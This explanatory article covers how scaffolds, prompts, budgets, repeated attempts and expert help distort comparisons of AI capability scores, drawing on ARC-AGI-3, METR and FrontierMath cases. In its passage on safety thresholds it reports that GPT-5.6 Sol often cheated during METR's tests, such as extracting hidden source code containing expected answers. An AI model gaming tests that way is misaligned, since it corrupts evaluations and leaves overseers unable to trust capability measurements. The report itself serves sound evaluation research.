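# How scaffolds, prompting and expert help distort comparisons of AI capability

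## What a capability score measures

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs with a language model. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it than when a non-specialist did.

A capability score is a number meant to show how well an AI system does some kind of work. It is usually the share of tasks the system completes from a fixed set, called a benchmark. Newspapers, buyers and regulators tend to attribute the score to a model, the trained network that takes in text and produces more text. But a model cannot open a file or run a program without other software, and its output depends on what someone asks it to do and how they ask. The score therefore measures the combination of model, software and prompting.

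### From task to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses an invented coding task as an example. The system under test has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password.

The run begins with a prompt, which describes the task and usually includes standing instructions about how to work and which tools exist. The model replies with text that includes a request, for instance to read the login code. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so a program around it, called the scaffold, reads the file, adds the contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The scaffold also makes the edits the model proposes, runs the tests it requests and returns the output. On a hard task this loop may repeat hundreds of times.

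A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so on a long task the scaffold has to cut or summarise the earlier exchange. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this compaction. If the summary leaves out a detail, the model has to find it again or work without it. The loop stops when the model marks the work as finished or when a budget runs out, which may be a cap on turns, hours, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

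Then a grader marks the result. In the password example, two tests check that the repaired program rejects an empty password and a missing one. A good grader checks the final state, not the model's own account of it. If a flight-booking system reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers run each task several times, and how they combine the results can change the score a lot. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance of passing three times out of three. By the same arithmetic, it has about a 98% chance of passing at least once in three.

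Different testers make different choices at each of these steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared four code libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. No two used the same prompt and settings, and the default temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, was 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the library. Other differences are accidental. Some companies that host open models cut answers off below the length they advertise, or return errors when traffic is heavy, and a tester who counts those errors as wrong answers gives the model a lower score because of its host's faults.

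Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, put the general point as a formula. They write an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, as the pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the "harness", another word for the scaffold. They then divide H into six parts:

- the interface through which the model observes its surroundings;
- the manager that decides what goes into its context;
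- the control loop;
- the interface that turns its requests into actions;
- the store of files and past steps;
- the layer that checks the work and enforces limits such as the budget.

A tester can change any of the six while M stays exactly the same, and the score may move.

### The basic terms

Six terms recur from here on, each with one fixed meaning.

- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when to call it again. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, are scaffolds.
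- A configuration is everything that produced a score: model version, settings, scaffold, prompt, compute budget and human help. One model in Codex CLI with ten million tokens to spend is one configuration, and the same model with a hundred million is another.
- Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting, scaffolding, extra compute or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A tester who sees a model lose its plan halfway through long tasks, and gives it a file for notes, is doing elicitation.
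- The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester obtained and the score better elicitation would have obtained from the same model. If a plain prompt gets 40% and a better one would have got 55%, the gap is at least 15 points.
- Access is what a party can use: which models and settings, how much compute, which tools, and whose expertise. An engineer at the developer can run an unreleased version overnight on a thousand tasks; a student with a free account cannot.
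- A confound is a factor that differs between the things compared and also affects the result, so that a reader mistakes its effect for theirs. If one model gets ten attempts at each task and its rival gets one, the number of attempts is a confound.

The elicitation gap is hard to measure because nobody knows the better score until somebody obtains it. Any figure for the gap is therefore a lower bound. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. When AISI raised the budget on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. Such a result is best described as performance at that budget, with the ceiling unknown. OpenAI goes further and counts avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure whenever the tester's claim is about capability.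 Developers have an obvious interest in that rule where high scores sell products, but it applies equally to tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score is unwelcome to them.

### Why a gap between two scores is hard to read

Suppose laboratory A reports that its model completes 70% of a set of coding tasks. Its engineers ran the model in a scaffold they built for it, with prompts they tuned for weeks, and its own specialists advised on the approach. An outsider gives model B the same tasks with a plain one-paragraph prompt, and B completes 50%. The 20-point gap combines the effects of different models, scaffolds, prompts and expert help, and possibly of other differences such as budget.

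Suppose someone removes model A's advantages one at a time (the numbers are invented). Moving it to the outsider's simple scaffold lowers its score from 70% to 61%. Also switching to the plain prompt lowers it to 55%, and removing the specialists as well lowers it to 48%. The scaffold then accounts for 9 points of the original 20-point gap, the prompt for 6 and the specialists for 7. The model itself accounts for minus 2, because B scores 2 points higher under plain conditions. The two published scores can't distinguish this case from one in which model A itself accounts for all 20 points.

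The number of points attributed to each kind of help depends on the order in which the help is removed. A specialist's advice may help more when the scaffold is good enough for the model to act on it, so removing the specialists first might lower the score by 12 points instead of 7. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another.

Small handicaps also add up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate how losses could multiply with a hypothetical tester who falls slightly short of best practice on nine separate counts. If each shortfall preserves 95% of what the system could do, 63% is left after all nine, and at 90% each, only 39% is left. The calculation treats the shortfalls as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since in real use a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. The figures are not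 estimates for any particular test.

The more a task depends on tools and long runs, the less we can learn about two models from their scores alone. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model needs no tools, Epoch AI found that developers' own scores match those of independent testers. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. On a well-known coding benchmark, where tasks take many steps and tool calls, changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 15%.

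### Who has access to what

Developers have the most resources for getting results from a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the internal resources that OpenAI agreed to share with outside assessors in November 2026: model checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and the people who built the model. OpenAI's own researchers work with all of these. A developer can also tune a scaffold and a model to each other before anyone outside has seen either.

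Government institutes often test models before release, but usually with little time. Third parties commonly get only black-box access, which means they can send queries and read the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-release tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as examples of deeper access. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that evaluators with under three weeks usually have no time to build a scaffold for the model or repeat a failed test. The institutes also have very unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek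 and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint testing exercises by the institutes' international network and found that the institutes leading the exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

Independent evaluators get only the access a developer agrees to give them, and the terms vary. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited working text), and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. METR says the review changed none of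 its conclusions. Access has widened since. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR staff working inside Anthropic from October with roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Other evaluators there start with less access and need approval to publish. OpenAI's November agreements cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The first assessments under these agreements concern alignment and safeguards, so they may do little for capability comparisons for now.

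Academics mostly test public models on a research budget and publish well after the experiment. Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, to rank the models tested in 12,668 papers. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best model publicly available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies on estimated test dates. In the 746 papers that state a test date and tested a ranked model, the median gap is 3.52 points. Few papers give enough detail for readers to correct the comparison. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclose whether that mode was on.

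Free users tend to have a lighter model, fewer messages and little control over settings. Paying users generally get current models, some choice of settings and a polished scaffold such as Claude Code, but with usage limits and every safeguard switched on. Usage limits and safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, as Charnock and colleagues point out about evaluators who have only the commercial version. In an August post on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) says that some professional tests run with lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability.

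Expertise does not follow this order. A number theorist with an ordinary subscription may well get more out of a model on a number theory problem than the developer's evaluation team does, as one would expect from the AlphaEvolve remark.

### What depends on the comparison

Capability scores are commonly used to rank models. A company choosing between two models compares their scores in a table, which rarely shows when one model was tested with a tuned scaffold and the other with a default one. If the ranking would reverse under equal conditions, the company buys the wrong model for its purpose.

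The same problem arises with claims of scientific discovery, where credit is at stake instead of money. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but they attribute the best results to a combination of human expertise and computation. The user also typically supplies the verifier, the program that scores each candidate answer. A comparison between these results and an amateur's failed attempt with a different system therefore reflects differences between the users as well as the systems.

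The stakes are higher for safety thresholds, because a low score can be the reason a developer releases a model. METR tried to estimate how long a human would need for the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that held the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Changing one grading rule therefore moved the result by a factor of more than twenty, with the same model and the same runs. METR regarded none of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It based its judgement that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

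The last kind of judgment is about what the public can do with a model, and it can be too low or too high. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general. They describe a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, with a bare prompt and no tools, and that newspapers report as proof that AI fails at diagnosis. A doctor with a current subscription would learn little from the study about the system she uses. She would be equally misled by a laboratory's best score if the laboratory needed an unreleased version, a hundred million tokens and a team of specialists to get it.

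## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

A doctor choosing a subscription and a regulator judging whether a model is too dangerous to release need different tests of the same models. The doctor wants to know what the product will do for her at her level of skill. The regulator wants to know what the model could do for someone with more money, better software and bad intentions. Testers can't decide what to hold equal until they have settled on a purpose. For example, a difference in scaffold confounds a ranking of models, but it belongs in a comparison of products because the buyer gets the scaffold along with the model.

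### Four questions

Most comparisons try to answer one of four questions, and each needs its own conditions.

| Question | What the tester keeps equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under identical conditions? | Tasks, grading, scaffold, prompt, tools, budget, number of attempts | Only the model |
| What can each model do at its best? | Tasks, grading, and the effort that goes into tuning each model | Scaffold, prompts and settings |
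| Which product is better as sold? | Tasks, grading, and a limit on price or time | The model together with its maker's scaffold |
| What does a typical user get? | Tasks, grading, and the kind of user | Whatever plan, settings and prompts those users choose |

A fixed-scaffold comparison is the natural choice for ranking models. If every model runs in the same software under the same limits, the tester can't favour one by working harder on it, and other people can repeat the test. But the ranking holds only for that scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that any standard scaffold contains design choices whose effects depend on the properties of the model. For instance, a scaffold that cuts off old messages does more harm to models that rely on them.

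A best-effort comparison suits questions about the limits of what models can do, especially dangerous capabilities. If a model could help an attacker only after someone had built it a good scaffold, a test in a plain scaffold would miss the danger. But because the size of the elicitation gap is unknown, a laboratory that works for three months on its own model and an afternoon on a rival's can honestly describe both results as the best it obtained. Long tuning also tends to fit the scaffold to the test. Engineers fix the causes of the failures they see, and may end up with software that does well on those tasks but hardly better on others. In a fair version, engineers work on each model for the same number of hours, using practice tasks, and don't see the scored tasks until the end.

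Buyers should compare products, testing each model in its maker's scaffold because that is where they will use it. They don't need to know how the scaffold works. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues took from a public leaderboard. A firm that plans to use Claude Code should care about the 55.4%, but crediting that score to the model alone would be a large mistake. Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from the change of scaffold, while the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard one.

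A test with typical users best predicts what most people will get from AI. The tester recruits people like the intended users and lets them work with the plans, default settings and prompts they would have chosen anyway. Claims that AI does or doesn't help doctors or students should rest on tests of this kind. These tests are a poor guide to what a determined user can achieve, because an average doesn't show the results of someone who rewrites a prompt ten times and then builds a tool to automate the rewriting. They are therefore unsuitable for judging misuse, where one determined person may be enough to cause harm.

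### The argument for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues take the strictest position on the first of these uses. They argue that scores on long tasks are valid for comparing models only if the testers disclose the scaffold.

Part of their argument comes from how such systems work. The scaffold controls what the model remembers from one call to the next, and also how it learns of its mistakes. If a command fails, the scaffold determines whether the model receives the error message at once, some steps later or not at all. The paper names three quantities that depend on the scaffold:

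- stability, meaning that a run on average does not move away from its goal;
- context drift, the speed at which relevant information drops out of the context;
- control lag, the number of steps between the detection of a fault and the moment the model receives a correction.

A better model makes fewer mistakes but, in their account, cannot make up for a scaffold that gives it no useful feedback on them.

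They then state the claim in terms of variance. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in scaffold H. The scaffold variance, HV, is the variance of B across scaffolds with the model held fixed, and the model variance, MV, is its variance across models with the scaffold held fixed. They claim that HV is often at least as large as MV for frontier models of comparable ability on long tasks. They also expect a sizeable interaction between model and scaffold, and a ranking found in one scaffold can be attributed to the models alone only if that interaction is small. They accept either running every model in one named scaffold or using a crossed design as a remedy.

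To test the claim, they ran three models (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, with two runs for each pairing. The simplest scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The middle one compressed the history and retried failed calls, and the fullest also checked the model's work and could roll it back. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Because variance is measured in squared points, this means the spread in scores was about 2.8 times as wide across scaffolds as across models.

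This ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds they tested. They chose three models that stood within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, which keeps MV small, and they deliberately made the scaffolds very unequal, which makes HV large. Without the plainest scaffold, their scores give a ratio of about 3.3 instead of 7.8. Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5 points from the middle scaffold to the fullest, where it finished 5 points behind GLM-5.1, so in that comparison the scaffold mattered less than the choice of model. The order of the models changed between scaffolds, but half of the reversals they count involve a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

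The tasks are also a weak test of a thesis about long work, because 91 of the 100 take a person less than an hour, according to the benchmark's labels. The scaffold may well matter more on longer tasks, as the argument implies, but this experiment can't show that. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the 7.8 figure applies elsewhere. They also admit that they cannot independently decide which models are "comparable", since leaderboard positions depend on scaffolds.

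Disclosing the scaffold is a good rule, but it isn't enough to make a comparison valid, and it isn't always necessary. If a table states that one model ran in Claude Code and its rival in Codex CLI, the reader learns that there is a confound but can't remove it, so the paper also calls for a fixed scaffold or a crossed design. If one model completes 90% of the tasks and another 5%, a reader can usually trust the order without knowing the details, and the paper excludes such lopsided pairs from its thesis. The gap has to be very wide, because changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by nearly 48 points in one case the paper cites. It also allows that a customer may judge model and scaffold together, so its rule applies only to people who want to rank the models.

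### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it.

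Astra scored 62.7% on the non-public "semi-private" games in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering.

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard and Adapter |
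|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 and $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 and $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 and $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 and $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 and $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 and $17,000 |

The two scaffolds differ in what the model keeps between turns. In the Standard harness, Astra has the same minimal interface as any other company's model and keeps only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

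OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier, for an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

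The famous Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% differ in reasoning effort as well as scaffold, because the first was run at max and the second at high. At equal effort, the gap between scaffolds is about 36 points at max and 45 at high. ARC Prize bases each figure on a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. Its testing policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that, so any model that was actually held to the cap had a smaller budget.

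ARC Prize treats the Standard result as a like-for-like comparison because every provider's model gets the same interface. It adds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should solve the games under those conditions. It uses the adapter separately to test how well a model does with the context management its provider built for it. In late November 2026, its policy still provided for both kinds of result, with separate labels.

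OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%. It also quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That figure also comes from an adapter run. The announcement's claim is accurate as a description of Astra with OpenAI's context features. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

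Astra's 99.9% became misleading when people compared it with older scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the widely shared comparison was with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had run in a different harness, the Standard one. TNW had published the same pair of scores without mentioning this difference. When both models run in the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Changing the model therefore added 55 points, more than the 37 points between Astra's best scores in the two scaffolds, so the model mattered more than the scaffold in this case. Zhang and colleagues could reply that Sol and Astra are not comparable models, but that would be hard to establish without relying on the kind of scores they distrust.

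OpenAI has a serious objection to calling the Standard harness neutral. It trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so a scaffold that discards the reasoning handicaps them. OpenAI therefore recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with the settings used in ChatGPT and Codex. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a product, but ranking models this way would let each company pick its own conditions, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result.

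François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he would allow general settings available to any customer, but not scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report settings and costs. Parity is easily lost, as in the article's own comparison of Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score comes from OpenAI's scaffold and the public games, while Opus 5's comes from the official scaffold and the semi-private games.

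A fair adapter comparison would need to run every model in a scaffold that suits it equally well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in Strands' own scaffold, against 30.16% in the official test. Strands is reporting on its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, both models score close to the maximum with good scaffolds, and best-effort scores on ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank them.

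### Whether help reveals an ability or supplies one

Chollet's line between general settings and tailored scaffolds rests on a more basic distinction between help that reveals an ability poor conditions were hiding and help that supplies an ability the model lacks. Elicitation is supposed to reveal what the model can already do, as glasses let a pupil show what she knows in an exam. Help that supplies a missing ability is more like a crib sheet, because the knowledge comes from somebody else.

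ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, deliberately built an extreme example of expert help. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness", described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". The harness scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the best models in the official test scored below 1%. That difference doesn't show that a model had learned to play the games.

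Most cases are less obvious, and the most useful check is to keep the help fixed and test it on tasks its builders have not seen. Before the launch, the benchmark's designers hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then ran the scaffolds on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one, but in another game it scored 0% both ways. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the screen and carry out a suitable strategy once it had one. Its failure in the other game shows that the scaffold had not given it a general ability to find strategies, which a test on the first game alone would not have revealed.

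The tester should also check how much of the answer the help contains. The software company Agno gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small and cheap model, notes on what GPT-5.6 had learned from playing games. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports that Flash's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, while its output fell from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000. If the notes described the same games, they may have contained the rules and perhaps the winning moves. In that case the result shows that a small model can follow written instructions, which is valuable to a company with many similar cases, but not that it can work out an unfamiliar game. Giving the model notes from one set of games and testing it on another would show whether it can.

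If neither check gives a clear answer, two further experiments are easy to run. The first gives the same help to a much weaker model. If that model does almost as well, most of the ability came from the help. The second runs the original model many times without help. If it finds the solution once in fifty attempts, a hint that makes it succeed every time has made an existing ability reliable. If it never finds the solution, the hint may have supplied the missing step, although repeated failures can't prove that.

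By these checks, the Provider Adapter reveals an ability Astra already had. OpenAI's settings are general features of its interface and contain nothing about the games, and the high scores came on semi-private games. Any reasoning the adapter carried forward was Astra's own. The Standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model plays when it must decide for itself what to write down, but 62.7% is too low an estimate of what Astra can do.

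Tools are harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which gave the model a sandbox for running its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. The sandbox contained no answers and would be equally useful in other games. But the programs did some of the searching that human players do in their heads, and the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together. A buyer whose product includes a sandbox can use those results as they are, but anyone comparing Astra with those human players has reason to subtract the tools' contribution.

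A regulator assessing danger likewise has to count the whole result if an attacker could easily get the notes, tools or expert that produced the high score, even if that help supplied most of the ability.

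## Listing what each side had access to

A tester who knows what a comparison is for can list what each side had access to. A table with one column per side is enough, with "unknown" wherever a report gives no information. Any row where the columns differ or either entry is "unknown" may contain a confound.

| Item | How it moves a score | How its absence from a report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and release status | Models with similar names can be a generation apart, and an unreleased one may be ahead of anything on sale | The report names only "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4", without an exact version or a test date |
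| Reasoning setting | Longer reasoning usually helps on hard tasks | One score, with no effort level, for a model that offers several |
| Safeguards | A refusal normally counts as a failure | No count of refusals in a test of hacking or biology |
| Fine-tuning rights | Further training can remove refusals or teach the model the kind of task | The report describes prompting only, and is silent on what the developer allowed |
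| Tools | A code interpreter or search engine does work that the model does badly alone | No list of tools, or no word on internet access |
| Tokens | A low cap stops runs that would have succeeded later | No cap, no cost and no count of the runs that hit the limit |
| Number of attempts | More tries give more chances of a success | A "best" result without a first-try score, or a list of solved problems without the number tried |
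| Machine resources | A program that runs out of memory can end the run | No memory or time limits, and crashes mixed in with wrong answers |
| Sight of the test problems | A model may have learned the answers, or engineers may have tuned the scaffold to them | The problems were public before the model's training data ended, and there is no held-out set |
| Engineering time | Engineers find the causes of failures and fix them one by one | A "custom" scaffold with no account of how long it took to build |

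The list will usually have many unknowns. In the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, 71.9% of papers described the prompting strategy where it applied, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools described tool use. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) gave every setting that applied to the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor drafted a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, in response. Readers can sometimes narrow down an unknown themselves. For example, a test date limits which versions could have been in use, and dividing the cost per task by the public token price gives a rough token count.

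Engineering time tends to be the hardest entry to fill in, because few teams log it and much of the work happens before the official test. A usable substitute is to list how many scaffold versions a team tried and whether it tried them on the scored tasks. Permission to fine-tune the model matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities. An outside tester who may only send prompts can't find out what a model would do after training on a few thousand examples of an attack, but anyone who had stolen the model's weights could run that training.

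### Attempts

The number of attempts has an effect that we can calculate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt (p = 0.3), its chance of solving it at least once is 51% in two attempts, 76% in four and about 94% in eight. A laboratory that counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds can therefore report a score three times as high as a rival that uses an identical model but allows only one attempt. Researchers call the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt coverage, or pass@n.

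The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It also assumes a perfect selector, meaning a person or program that picks out a correct attempt whenever there is one. In practice both assumptions tend to fail, and users then get a lower score than the formula predicts.

Suppose a model solves half of the tasks in a benchmark 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 30%, but eight attempts at every task give a coverage of just under 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if tasks differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage rather than a prediction. They measured almost no dependence between attempts at the same task, so coverage falls below that bound because tasks vary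 in difficulty.

Repeated attempts can solve far fewer problems than a model's average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Using the model's success rates on individual problems, Iyengar (2026) calculates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that it would solve only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128. Adding attempts by a different model may not help much. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, another small model, have a correlation of 0.80 across problems, which means they mostly struggle with the same ones.

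Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a smaller example, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro, by now an old model, solved six in the web app and six in Epoch's own scaffold, for a total of eight different problems. If the problems were equally hard and the runs independent, the formula would have predicted about eleven.

Selection is the bigger obstacle for most users, who have no answer key. Their selector might be a set of software tests, a majority vote among the answers or a second model acting as judge, and all of these make mistakes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a simple case. Let the checker accept a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and let the system submit a random answer from those accepted. Write a = tp for the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted at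 all. The probability of submitting a correct answer after n attempts is then

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

If p is again 0.3 and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, eight attempts succeed about 77% of the time, compared with 94% with a perfect checker. Even a thousand attempts would succeed only about 79% of the time, because a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, does not change with n.

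Real selectors often do worse. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's majority-vote accuracy levels off near 43%, while coverage rises to 98%. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9% on a hard set of problems, but the accuracy of the selected answer stayed near 38%. Bay and Yearick explain that more votes can even make results worse, because when a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, extra attempts make that answer more certain to win.

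The practical value of a pass@n score depends on how the user would find the correct attempt. In mathematics with a proof checker, or programming with very thorough tests, the user can find it mechanically, so the score is close to the success rate a buyer gets by paying for all n attempts. For a legal memo or a diagnosis, comparisons should use the score of the selected answer.

Testers also repeat runs to make an average more precise, which doesn't raise the expected score. The returns diminish here too, because attempts at the same problem resemble each other more than attempts at different problems do. Bay and Yearick calculate that if attempts at a problem have a correlation of 0.1, no number of them can give more precision than ten independent attempts would. After a few repeats, testers with money left should normally spend it on more problems.

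### The FrontierMath Erdős budgets

Mathematical proof comes close to having a perfect selector, so it is a good area for studying how budget and the number of attempts affect results. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and he thought were especially hard and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program checks the result.

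In the official run that Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and variations in the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the compute cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture. Both 2 and 5 are correct results, but only the benchmark run's 2 is comparable with the other models' zeros, because those models got no further attempts. Epoch does not count the 5 as a benchmark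 score.

The results per conjecture are a clear case of unequal difficulty:

| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, all unsuccessful. About 7% of attempts succeeded (14 of about 200). At that rate, three attempts at each of 68 equally hard conjectures would have solved about 13, not five. A single attempt at each conjecture solved the two that Astra can solve reliably but missed 548 and 571, which it solved in only one attempt out of three. All four solutions to conjectures 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the official limit would have excluded them even in the official run.

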